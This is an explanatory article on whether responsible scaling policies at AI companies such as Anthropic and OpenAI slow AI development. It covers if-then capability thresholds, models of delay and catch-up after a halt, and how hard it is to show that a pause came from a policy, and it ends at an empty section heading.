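# Do responsible scaling policies slow AI development? What counts as a slowdown and how to measure it

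## What these policies promise

A responsible scaling policy (RSP) is a public document in which an AI company states in advance which model abilities would be too dangerous for its current safeguards, and what it will do if a model has them. Its response could range from tightening security to halting development. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted its RSP in September 2023 and has kept the name in every revision since. Documents of this kind are generally called safety frameworks, and other examples include OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Meta's Frontier AI Framework.

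These documents deal with catastrophic risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, uses the term for the most severe harms that advanced AI might cause, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic handles lesser harms elsewhere, for instance in its rules for users.

A company that follows its responsible scaling policy may one day have to stop doing something profitable, which is why people argue about whether these policies slow AI development. Stopping can mean different things depending on how far along a model is.

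### Where a company can stop

In the first stage, pretraining, a neural network learns to predict an enormous body of text and other data, using many thousands of chips over weeks or months. This produces a set of weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who steals the weights has the model, so much of what safety frameworks require is ordinary information security.

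Reinforcement learning follows pretraining. The model attempts tasks, a grader or an automatic check scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. A company can repeat this many times, so a model's abilities can keep rising without a new pretraining run.

Then the company's own staff start to use the model. The public doesn't see this internal use, but the model can help write the code and run the experiments for its successor. Anthropic's policy requires the company to report on some models it hasn't released, including any it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

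The next stage is limited release, to selected customers or outside testers, and the last is general release, to anyone with an account. Safeguards can differ between these stages. Anthropic's revised policy of October 2024 required intensive red-teaming (attempts by testers to break the safeguards) before general access to a model that needed its stronger protections. Access controls and monitoring were enough for internal use and for sufficiently trusted customers.

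A company can halt at any of these points, and the point it chooses affects what work can continue. A company that holds back a general release may still use the model internally and train the next one, while a company that cancels a pretraining run may keep selling all its existing models.

### The if-then commitment

In September 2023, a week after Anthropic's first policy took effect, METR published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, which described such policies in general terms. METR, then called ARC Evals, is a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. According to METR, an RSP specifies what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protective measures, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue deploying AI systems or scaling up their capabilities until those measures improve. METR uses "scaling" to include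 better tools, prompting and fine-tuning as well as bigger training runs.

METR asked for five components in a good RSP:

- Limits: the specific observations that would show it is, or might well be, unsafe to continue scaling.
- Protections: the parts of the current safeguards that the company needs in order to contain catastrophic risk.
- Evaluation: the procedures for catching early warning signs that a model is nearing a limit.
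- Response: whether the company is prepared to pause further capability improvements if a model passes a limit and protections cannot catch up quickly.
- Accountability: how outsiders can check that the company is doing all this, and how it avoids changing the policy in a rush or out of sight.

The core of such a policy is an if-then commitment. If a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place, or work stops. The level of ability that triggers this requirement is a capability threshold. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) express the same logic in risk-management terms, with one measurable indicator for the risk, *r*, and another for the strength of the safeguards, *c*. The company sets thresholds *r\** and *c\** and promises that whenever *r* ≥ *r\**, it will also have *c* ≥ *c\**. If it cannot raise *c* to *c\**, it should pause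 development or deployment until it can. Stelling and colleagues add that the thresholds need a safety margin, since dangerous abilities may appear unexpectedly.

So a company must halt only when its model has a dangerous ability and the safeguards for it aren't ready. It can continue if its tests find no such ability, or if they find one but the safeguards were ready in time. METR intended this, hoping that people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it was too early to worry could both accept a rule that halts development when dangerous abilities appear and otherwise lets it continue.

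METR uses biological weapons as an example. A language model good enough at biology might guide a would-be terrorist through laboratory procedures that now require an expert, so the developer commits to evaluating its systems for this ability. If an evaluation shows that a model has the ability to a strong degree, the model is past the threshold and the developer needs two safeguards. It must use monitoring, usage restrictions or training that makes the model refuse very reliably to ensure that no user, inside or outside the company, can get the model to help with bioweapons. It must also secure the model's weights well enough that no malicious actor could steal them.

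If the developer cannot prevent misuse, it does not deploy the model, even internally. If it cannot secure the weights, it protects them as well as it can and does not develop any more models with such capabilities until its security is good enough. A developer with both safeguards can keep selling the system, and METR thought there would be good reason to, because the same abilities would probably be useful in medical research.

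These policies depend on the tests. METR conceded that the science of evaluating models for catastrophic risk was very new, and that nobody could be sure of finding measures that catch early warning signs without constant false alarms.

Anthropic's current policy has a threshold for much the same danger. A model crosses the threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The matching safeguards include classifiers (smaller models that screen for dangerous exchanges), screening exemptions for trusted users only, payments to people who find ways around the screening, and security controls.

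Other thresholds are harder to define. Anthropic considers its threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research crossed if its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost. It also considers the threshold crossed if AI progress reaches, or is expected to reach, double the fastest sustained rate the company has seen without significant help from AI, and the automation of research plausibly explains much of the difference. Double the rate means two years of progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is 9-fold, and a year at double speed brings a gain of 9 × 9 = 81-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough by itself, because twice the input does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

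In November 2026 Anthropic said that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes an amendment to the company's share prospectus in which Anthropic bases the finding on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on observations of current models. In a safety report published the day before, Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

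### How the idea spread

Anthropic's first policy took effect on 19 September 2023. It sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, each matched to a level of capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the original document as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

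OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with the first version of its own policy, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, a larger group of developers jointly and voluntarily committed to publishing such frameworks. Stelling and colleagues count twelve companies that have since done so, including Microsoft, Cohere and G42.

The second edition of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a small number of areas in which new AI abilities could cause severe harm, including biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that, based on internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had "critical" cyber capabilities under the framework. The trigger in that case was OpenAI's inability to rule out the capabilities,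 which is a lower bar than proof that the model has them.

METR described RSPs as a first step that companies could take on their own and warned that voluntary commitments would not be enough. Lawmakers have since built on these policies. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to submit a framework to the regulator. OpenAI (2026) responded in May with a separate Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit these laws, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation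 of its approach.

### When safeguards fall short

Under METR's 2023 model, a developer pauses if its protections cannot catch up, and stays paused until they do. METR suggested one exception. In some scenarios, a developer might continue if it judged its rivals' scaling unacceptably dangerous and had run out of other ways to prevent it. It would have to tell its staff, its board and the state authorities openly that its own scaling was no longer safe.

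Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy made the stop clauses depend heavily on competitors. The table compares these clauses with the wording that Stelling and colleagues found most common across the industry in 2025.

| Whose framework | Situation | What the company says it will do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | It has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
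| Anthropic, July 2026 | It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay development and deployment as needed until it can |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |
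| Anthropic, July 2026 | Any other case | "Strongly consider" pausing development or deployment to make its models safer |
| Most of the twelve developers that Stelling and colleagues assessed, 2025 | The company faces a major decision, such as whether to pause development | Act in terms such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" |

Anthropic's policy defines a "highly capable" model as one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. The first two clauses therefore do not cover a model that is dangerous only because it could help someone make a known chemical weapon. For that danger, Anthropic promises to keep its protections at least as strong as they are now. It also says that it expects to meet its own recommended standard continuously but cannot guarantee it. Meeting that standard requires a strong argument that using or stealing the model will not make individuals or small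 teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm.

The fourth row is more a permission than a duty. According to its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) revised the text in April to clarify that it may pause development whenever it sees fit, even where the policy does not require it. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, has since written in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", though Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He does want the industry to slow down, and reports that Anthropic has taken first voluntary steps, which it hopes to formalise over time.

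A policy that might stop a company does not necessarily slow AI development. A company could delay a release by a month and still finish its next model on schedule. Before concluding that a policy slowed AI development, we need to define what would have to change, and for whom.

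## What it means to slow development

A policy slows development if it makes some capability arrive later than it otherwise would. Take a capability *m*, such as finishing a month-long software project without help. Let *T*₀(*m*) be the date a company would get a model with that capability if it had no policy, and *T*₁(*m*) the date it gets one with the policy. The milestone delay is *T*₁(*m*) − *T*₀(*m*).

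The default path is the course that capabilities would have taken without the policy, and nobody ever observes it. If a company pauses a training run in March and finishes the model in June, researchers can record the June date but can only guess when the company would have finished without the pause, however good their data.

A policy can delay some capabilities more than others, so the claim that it delayed a company by a month is incomplete unless it names the capability. The delay also depends on whose models count. Company delay is how much later one company's own models reach a capability, and frontier delay is how much later the first company to reach it does so. Frontier delay can be zero even when one company is delayed, if a rival continues development.

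Recent proposals to slow AI use the same kind of definition. In summer 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. A week later, in August, the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes forecasts and policy proposals, defined pacing in *How to pace the US frontier* as "moderating the time at which AIs above a specified capability level are developed", either in one country or worldwide. Under this definition, a model counts from the day it is developed, even if it is never released.

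Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, turned the idea into a formula in November. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, describes a development deadline, which caps how many months late any capability may arrive. He writes *F* for the level of capability, *t*(*F*) for the date on which a company reaches it, and *t*₀(*F*) for the date on which it would have done so at full speed. The largest delay at any level is then

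*D* = max over all *F* of [*t*(*F*) − *t*₀(*F*)]

and the deadline requires *D* ≤ *L*, where *L* stands for the lead over a rival. The cap applies at every level because the rival could overtake at any of them. A company that falls 14 months behind early on and finishes only five months late has still broken a 12-month deadline.

Gan asks how much delay a regulator can accept, but *D* works equally well for asking how much delay a policy has caused.

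Some writers define slowing by its aim instead. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* includes any action that requires safety before a specific development, on the grounds that this implies slower progress. By this definition, every if-then commitment would be a slowdown. But comparing dates may show no delay. *T*₁ equals *T*₀ if the safeguards are ready when the dangerous model arrives and preparing them diverted no resources from building it.

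### Length of halt and length of delay

A company that pauses development for six weeks will usually end up less than six weeks behind on later work. Chips keep arriving during the pause and researchers elsewhere keep finding better algorithms, so the first training run afterwards can be larger and more efficient than the one it replaces. A June 2026 essay, *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, calls this catch-up a snapback and predicts that it will recover part of the lost progress.

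Gan's model gives a way to calculate the catch-up from growing compute. It covers a future period that the AI Futures Project calls the takeoff period, which begins with the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering, and ends with an AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Capability *F* runs from 0 at the start of this period to 1 at the end. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months, a figure the AI Futures Project offered as an example.

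Compute grows at a steady rate *G*:

*K*(*t*) = *K*₀ e^(*Gt*)

In the scenario it doubles every six months. The company puts a share *x* of its compute into capability research, and capability rises at the speed

d*F*/d*t* = *φ*(*F*) × (*xK*)^*ε*

Here *φ*(*F*) is the productivity of research done with a model of capability *F*. Better models do research faster, and Gan assumes *φ* rises tenfold over the period. He sets the exponent *ε*, which governs how much extra compute helps, to one half, so a company needs four times the compute to go twice as fast. At full speed, half of all compute goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and the rest to customers.

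A company that starts late can therefore repeat the path it would have taken with a smaller share of its compute. Suppose it starts *τ* months late and cuts its research share from *x*₀ to *x*₀e^(−*Gτ*). Then, *u* months into its path,

*x*₀e^(−*Gτ*) × *K*(*τ* + *u*) = *x*₀*K*(*u*)

At each stage, the late company has the same research compute as it would have had at that stage if it had started on time, so it reaches every level of capability exactly *τ* months late. Gan calls this equality the replay identity. After a year's wait, compute has quadrupled, so one eighth of it provides as much as half did before.

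He wants the spare compute to go to safety research. But if a company halts for a year and then goes back to using its usual half of its compute for research, it has four times the research compute it would otherwise have had at each stage, and it begins to catch up.

What follows is arithmetic on Gan's scenario, for a company that halts all capability research for *h* months at the very start and then resumes its usual share. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so apart from the contribution of better models it doubles every 12 months, which is a growth rate of *g* = ln 2/12, or about 0.058 a month. Getting from one capability level to another takes a fixed amount of this research effort, whatever the date. Over the 18 months without a halt, the effort adds up to (e^(18*g*) − 1)/*g*, or about 31.7 months of work at the starting speed. With the halt, the company has done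 (e^(*gT*) − e^(*gh*))/*g* by month *T*. Setting the two equal gives the month in which it reaches the end:

*T* = (1/*g*) × ln(e^(*gh*) + e^(18*g*) − 1)

Six weeks is 1.38 months, so e^(*gh*) is 1.083, and e^(18*g*) is 2.828. *T* is therefore ln(2.911)/0.0578, or 18.5 months. The six-week halt delays the end by about 15 days.

The company missed about 1.4 months of work, measured at its starting speed. By month 18 it has 2.8 times as much research capacity, so it needs only half a month more to make it up.

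Capabilities that were due sooner are delayed more because there is less time to catch up. The next one after the halt arrives the full six weeks late, one due in month 6 arrives 30 days late, and one due in month 12 arrives 21 days late. Gan's own figures are for a 12-month halt at the start, which delays the next capability by 12 months and the end by 5.2 months.

These numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan says the scenario's magnitudes are judgments, not estimates. The table uses his equations to recalculate the effect of the same six-week halt, changing one assumption at a time.

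| Assumption | Delay at the end of the period |
|---|---|
| The scenario as it stands | 15 days |
| Compute doubles every 12 months instead of every 6 | 25 days |
| Compute stands still during the halt, then grows as before | 42 days |
| Research speed rises in proportion to compute | 6 days |
| Research speed does not depend on compute at all | 42 days |
| The halt comes in month 12 | 30 days |
| The whole period takes 9 months at full speed | 25 days |
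| The whole period takes 36 months at full speed | 5 days |

Better models speed up research in this scenario, but the size of this speedup doesn't change the final delay once the 18 months are fixed. This is because, at each level, the speedup helps the halted company as much as the one that never halted.

The effect of a halt depends heavily on how much compute grows during it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, states that installed compute keeps growing whatever the company does, and lists the growth rate as an assumption. Continued growth seems safe to assume for a halt of a few weeks, since companies order chips and data centres long in advance. An October 2026 paper, *Who Can Say No?*, cites an estimate by The Information, a technology news outlet, that Anthropic entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August. Many of those commitments run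 for years. Continued growth seems less safe to assume for a halt of a year, because a company with nothing new to sell might struggle to pay for the chips it has ordered, and investors might not fund the next order.

If a policy did reduce the growth of compute, the delay could be much longer than any halt. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, study METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI model can complete at a given reliability. In their model, compute is also needed for the experiments that produce better algorithms, and they derive that the time horizon grows in proportion to the growth of compute. Using OpenAI's projection of its own compute, they estimate that AI models will reach month-long tasks at 80 percent reliability seven years later than a simple extension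 of the trend would suggest. Their model rules out a takeoff driven by software alone, so someone who expects AI systems to speed up research without many more chips would expect a shorter delay.

How strongly research depends on compute is just as uncertain. Gan's square root lies between two extremes. If the bottleneck is experiments that must run one after another, or people who need time to think, extra chips after a halt recover very little of the lost progress. But people can keep thinking during a halt, which Gan's equation leaves out.

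A halt may also be only partial. The AI Futures Project considers a rule requiring companies to spend all their compute on serving customers, and warns that a company could still generate training data beforehand and its staff would keep making models cheaper to run. Compute diverted to safety research can also advance capabilities. In one variant of Gan's model, each unit of compute spent on safety advances capability a fifth as much as a unit spent on capability research. Because of effects like these, a halt delays development by less than the table suggests.

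The delay also depends on what the company does after the halt. If it resumes at the reduced share in the replay identity, it never catches up, and a 12-month halt delays everything after it by 12 months.

A company can also delay its milestones without halting anything. Suppose a safety framework permanently moves a tenth of research compute into testing and monitoring, so that capability research gets 45 percent of total compute instead of 50. By Gan's formula for a constant research share, the end of the period arrives 18 days late. This delay is slightly longer than the one from the six-week halt, though outsiders would see nothing stop. Taking the same compute from customers' share instead would cause no delay.

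### Release dates, rates and time at a level

Most slowdowns the public hears about are late releases. If a company finishes a model on 1 March but holds it back until 12 April, the release is six weeks late, but the milestone delay is zero if work on the next model continued in the meantime.

A late release may still have some effect on later models. Releases bring in revenue that companies use to buy chips. The AI Futures Project also points out that companies can train on logs from the models their customers use, so a late release can deprive them of data. These losses could well be small over six weeks, but a late release would have to slow development through them, so anyone arguing that it did needs to show that they occurred.

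A slowdown can also mean a lower rate of progress, which the LessWrong essay *an ai slowdown is better than a pause* recommends over a complete halt. Both delay milestones, but at different times. A company that has resumed after a halt is behind its default path but, in Gan's scenario, makes each further gain in capability faster than it would have without the halt. Anyone who measured only its current rate would conclude that the halt had sped it up.

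Another measure is time spent at a given level of capability, which many safety researchers care about most. The AI Futures Project wants extra time late in the takeoff period, when going too fast is more dangerous and AI systems can help with safety research. The snapback essay similarly argues that preparation does the most good in what it calls the critical window, a range of capabilities just short of the dangerous ones. A six-month pause that ends before the window opens delays the window without lengthening it, and the catch-up afterwards may even shorten it.

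Gan's equations show how far these measures can diverge. The table compares three policies, each of which delays at least one capability by 12 months and none by more. By his measure *D*, they slow the company equally. The 5.2 and 12.0 in the month 18 row are his results, and the other figures are calculated from his formulas.

| | 12-month halt at the start | 12-month halt when capability is halfway up the scale (month 15) | Research share cut from 50 to 7.7 percent throughout |
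|---|---|---|---|
| Delay of the first capability after the start | 12 months | None | Almost none |
| Delay of a capability due in month 6 | 9.3 months | None | 6.5 months |
| Delay of a capability due in month 12 | 7.0 months | None | 9.9 months |
| Delay of the end, due in month 18 | 5.2 months | 10.6 months | 12.0 months |
| Time spent in the upper half of the scale (2.9 months by default) | 2.1 months | 13.5 months, 12 of them halted | 3.8 months |

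The early halt delays every capability, yet it leaves the company less time with its most capable models than it would have had by default. The permanent cut in research delays the end by a year, but less than one month of that year falls in the upper half of the scale. This fits the AI Futures Project's complaint that fixed compute shares add most of their time at relatively low levels of capability. The halt in month 15 is far better than the other two for someone who wants more time with highly capable systems, while the permanent cut is best for someone who wants the end to come as late as possible.

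Spending more time at a level is not always safer. Gan treats the danger of keeping a model in use as accumulating month by month, so waiting helps only if safety research progresses enough in the meantime. The snapback essay likewise says that staying in the critical window without doing useful work could be harmful on balance, since thieves would have longer to steal the models.

### The choice of default path

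All of these figures compare a policy with Gan's default, "full speed", which he defines as the path a company follows with its usual allocation of compute and no regulation. That baseline suits his question of what a government rule would change. The effect of a company's own safety framework is harder to measure this way, because the company might have behaved in several different ways without it.

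If a framework leads a company to halt for six weeks at the start of Gan's scenario, the simplest comparison is with a case where the company has no policy and doesn't stop. That comparison attributes the whole 15-day delay to the framework. People usually have it in mind when they say that a safety policy slowed a company down. It tends to overstate the policy's effect because it assumes that a company without a published framework would have released or trained anything, regardless of its test results or the views of its customers, insurers and lawyers. It is also less realistic now that California law requires large developers to publish a framework.

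A second possible default is a weaker policy. Suppose that under it the company would have stopped for two weeks, which would have delayed the end by five days. The stronger policy is then responsible for about ten of the fifteen days of delay. This is the natural comparison when a company rewrites its rules, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Whether the rewrite sped the company up depends on how its new policy compares with its old one, rather than with no policy.

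Third, the same managers might have decided case by case. They would have had the same worries and read many of the same test results. If they would have stopped for four weeks on their own judgment, the framework added two weeks of halt and about five days of delay. If they would have stopped for six weeks anyway, it added nothing. It could even have sped them up: managers who would have waited eight weeks out of general unease, but resumed after six because the policy's conditions were met, reach the end about five days sooner. (All of these figures are arithmetic on the same scenario.)

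Attributable delay is the part of a delay that would not have happened without the safety framework. The case-by-case default isolates this part, but that default is also the hardest to establish, because it requires knowing what particular people would have done. Anthropic's policy allows pauses that it does not require, so a pause at Anthropic would not be enough to show that the policy caused it.

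A framework commits a company to run certain tests, and managers cannot react to a dangerous ability that nobody has looked for. The framework's effect therefore depends on whether managers deciding case by case would have run the same tests. If they would have, a halt is due mostly to their judgment. If they would have skipped the tests, the entire halt may be due to the framework, even if no clause required it.

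The last candidate baseline is a world in which the company does not exist. It can be used to measure only changes to the frontier, because the company has no timeline in that world. The company's researchers and chips would presumably have gone to someone else, and its rivals would have faced one fewer competitor. A firm with an exemplary safety framework might have slowed its own models by months compared with having no policy, and still have brought the frontier forward by joining the race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses another baseline for competition, comparing racing companies with the pace they would keep under a common rule. Every company slows down under that rule, so one company's framework could look strict compared with a world without it but lax compared with a world in which its rivals had agreed to the same limits.

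## When a promise or a halt counts as a pause

A pause is a deliberate halt to a named activity, with a condition or date for resuming. People often use the word more loosely when they argue about safety frameworks. Evan Hubinger, who helped draft Anthropic's first policy, called such policies a better kind of pause in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea and led Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal. Six questions help to work out what any particular promise or halt amounts to:

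1. Which activity stops, and what continues?
2. What triggers the halt?
3. What ends it, and who decides?
4. Can the company rewrite the rule first?
5. Is the motive safety, engineering or commerce?
6. Does anything happen later than it otherwise would?

If a company announces a pause without saying what it is pausing, outsiders learn little, because the pause could cover anything from one product launch to all training.

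The trigger for a pause can be a finding that a model is dangerous or a failure to show that it is safe, and the failure may come long before the finding. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards, ASL-3, because it could no longer make a strong enough case that the relevant risk was low. More than nine months later, according to Karnofsky, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-resourced randomised controlled trial. A rule requiring a halt when a company cannot show safety would have applied by May 2025 if the safeguards had not been ready, while a rule requiring proof of danger would still not have applied in February 2026.

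The condition for resuming matters as much as the trigger. Hubinger uses the word "stop" for a halt that has no such condition. A condition that nobody can meet has much the same effect. People generally understood Anthropic's old policy to require protection against state-backed hackers for its most capable future models. The company's leaders thought such models were reasonably likely within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the company so severely that the effect would be similar.

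In most frameworks, the company itself judges whether its safeguards are good enough to end a halt. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, the power to request external reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. An external review could make a bad decision embarrassing, but reviewing a report doesn't give the reviewer the power to decide when a halt ends.

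### Rewriting the rule

A company can also avoid a halt by changing the rule before it applies. Anthropic put eight versions of its policy into effect between September 2023 and May 2026, four of them in 2026. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, criticised one of the smaller changes in May 2025. About a week before announcing its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security requirement so that it no longer covered theft of model weights by employees with any access to systems that process them. Anthropic called the change minor, but Greenblatt doubted this because outsiders didn't know how many employees had such access.

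Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, argued in the comments on Karnofsky's post that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. He compared the policy to a website that promises never to share private messages, then deletes the promise from its privacy policy a week later and shares them. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whose reply appears in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), conceded that no version of the policy had made clear what a "commitment" was or what would happen if the company violated one.

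Karnofsky replies that "we can revise anytime" poorly describes what happened. He began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, and it took a year of effort. That is good evidence that removing a promise to stop is hard. It is weaker evidence that narrowing a single requirement is hard, and narrowing can also let a company avoid a halt if it would otherwise have failed to meet that requirement. Judging whether a company can escape a halt therefore means reading the safeguard requirements as closely as the pause clause.

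### Finding the motive

Companies halt work for many ordinary reasons, such as faulty chips, a training run that goes wrong, or a marketing department that wants to launch later. A halt can also have both safety and commercial motives, because a model that helps users commit crimes also harms the company's business.

A company's public explanation for a halt is weak evidence of the real reason, since safety is a more flattering reason than faulty hardware. Its actions during the halt are better evidence. If its staff spent six weeks building a missing safeguard and resumed once it passed its tests, safety is a good explanation for the halt. If they resumed the day new chips arrived, engineering problems explain the halt at least as well as safety does.

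None of this shows whether later models were delayed, because that depends on the default path. The table applies the questions to six debatable cases.

| Case | What stops | Is it a pause? | What decides whether later models are delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company promises to halt at a threshold that no model reaches | Nothing | No | How much work the company diverts to tests and safeguards beforehand |
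| Managers halt a training run that they would have halted without a policy | The run | Yes, if they set a condition or date for resuming | How much the company catches up afterwards; none of the delay is attributable to the policy |
| A company holds back a release but uses the model internally | Public access | Yes, but only of the release | Whether the company loses revenue or data that the next model needed, and what it does with the spare chips |
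| A company postpones a large training run while smaller experiments continue | The large run | Yes, if it sets a condition or date for starting | How much the experiments and newer chips improve the eventual run |
| A company moves staff from capability to safety work | No named activity | No | Whether capability research is short of people or short of chips |
| A new model may not assist research until a waiting period ends | Research use of the newest model | Yes, a short one for every model | How much better the new model is at research than the old one |

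Holding back a release can speed up development. It frees the chips that would have served customers, who use 45 percent of all compute in Gan's scenario. If the company moves some of that compute to capability research while it waits, the next model may arrive sooner. The public might correctly see the company as cautious but wrongly assume that its development had slowed.

A postponed training run is harder to classify. Companies have reason to postpone large runs even when they aren't worried about safety, because they don't want to use months of computing time on a method that next month's experiments will improve. If a company made the start of a run conditional on a safeguard, that would be good evidence of a safety pause. Karnofsky considered the same problem for regulation in an earlier essay, *We're Not Ready*. He guessed, though not confidently, that some partial pauses would be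 bad. He worried that a temporary ban on large training runs might leave companies free to improve algorithms and add hardware, and that progress after the ban could then be extraordinarily fast.

Moving staff is not a pause, because nothing stops, but it can still slow a company down. The effect is hard to calculate from Gan's equations, which include chips and models but not people. Moving some researchers would do little to slow a company whose researchers are waiting for chips, but it could greatly slow one that is short of good ideas.

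A waiting period can have a large effect, though it sounds like the mildest of the six. Suppose that in Gan's scenario the company must wait a month before using each capability gain for research, and that each equal step in capability raises research productivity by the same percentage. The period that takes 18 months at full speed then takes about 19.5, a delay of roughly six weeks. A six-week halt of all capability research at the start delays the end by only 15 days.

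The waiting period has more effect because it applies to every model, including the last ones. In the final month of the default path, research productivity rises by more than 75%, so researchers who must use a month-old model are at a serious disadvantage. This is calculated from one scenario, and a company whose models improved more slowly would lose less. Outsiders would probably not notice the effect, since research continues throughout.

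### The attribution problem

Karnofsky does not believe that any frontier AI company will slow down significantly on its own because of a responsible scaling policy. A commenter under his post, who said they had no decision-making power at Anthropic, agreed, arguing that if a company does pause, its managers would have wanted to pause anyway, for the same reasons that made them want to write the policy.

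This makes it hard to learn much from comparing companies. Cautious managers write strict frameworks and also stop when they are worried, so companies with strict frameworks would pause more often even if nobody consulted the framework when deciding to pause. If the commenter is right about every case, every voluntary pause has an attributable delay of zero, however long it lasts.

A prior promise could still matter if it changed the decision that managers faced. Let *B* be what they think a halt is worth and *C* what they think it costs. Without a promise, they halt if *B* > *C*. A published promise may make the halt cheaper to defend, by an amount *d*, because the company can tell investors and staff that it is following its own rules. It may also add a penalty *R* for going ahead regardless. They now halt if *B* > *C* − *d* − *R*, so the promise changes their decision only when

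*C* − *d* − *R* < *B* ≤ *C*

On this reading, the commenter claims that managers are rarely in that range. They would have to consider a halt not quite worthwhile on its own, and the promise would have to be enough to change their decision.

There is some evidence that published standards make caution easier to defend. After Anthropic published a report explaining how it met its ASL-3 standard, staff who were considering changes to the safeguards often pointed out that they would have to explain them in the next update. Karnofsky thinks this discouraged changes that would increase risk. But those decisions concerned filters and customer exemptions, and halting a training run is a far greater sacrifice. He also thinks a unilateral pause would have made Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" in the political environment of early 2026, which suggests that a published rule would not have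 made a long halt much easier to defend.

There is better evidence of a penalty for going back on a promise. The Wall Street Journal described Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy as dialling back its safety commitments, and many people who follow the company closely accused it of breaking its word. Mowshowitz argues that this anger was the old policy's enforcement mechanism. A critic commenting on Karnofsky's post wrote that people had made career decisions based on the promise to pause. Karnofsky agreed that this was probably partly true but said he had seen few specifics.

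Anthropic made the change anyway, so the penalty was smaller than the gain its leaders expected. The company was avoiding a halt that might have lasted years, for which *C* would have been enormous. For a two-week halt, *C* would be far smaller, and the same penalty might be enough to change the decision. Prior promises are therefore more likely to cause short halts than long ones.

Because a penalty applies only after managers admit that a model crossed the threshold, it also gives them a reason not to admit it. GovAI reports that Anthropic cited this incentive when it justified the rewrite. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards were on track, but he does not think the company made unreasonable calls as a result. Still, a harsher penalty for breaking a promise might lead to fewer halts if it made managers less willing to find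 that the conditions for a halt had been met.

A promise can lead a company to build safeguards early, long before any halt. Karnofsky believes that without something very much like its responsible scaling policy, Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) involving chemical and biological weapons. Researchers prioritised the necessary classifiers largely because of the policy. Engineers then had to fit the classifiers into production systems, other staff had to handle complaints from customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and the partners that host Anthropic's models had to run the same classifiers.

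Karnofsky was the rewrite's main author, so he has an interest in showing that such policies can work, and nobody can observe how Anthropic would have behaved without one. But his account is specific, and he volunteers that he is unsure the effort was worth it. If he is right, the policy changed the company's behaviour considerably without any halt. It may have slowed capability research a little by taking up people's time. It also made a halt less likely, because the safeguards were ready when the policy required them.

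### Insurance without delay

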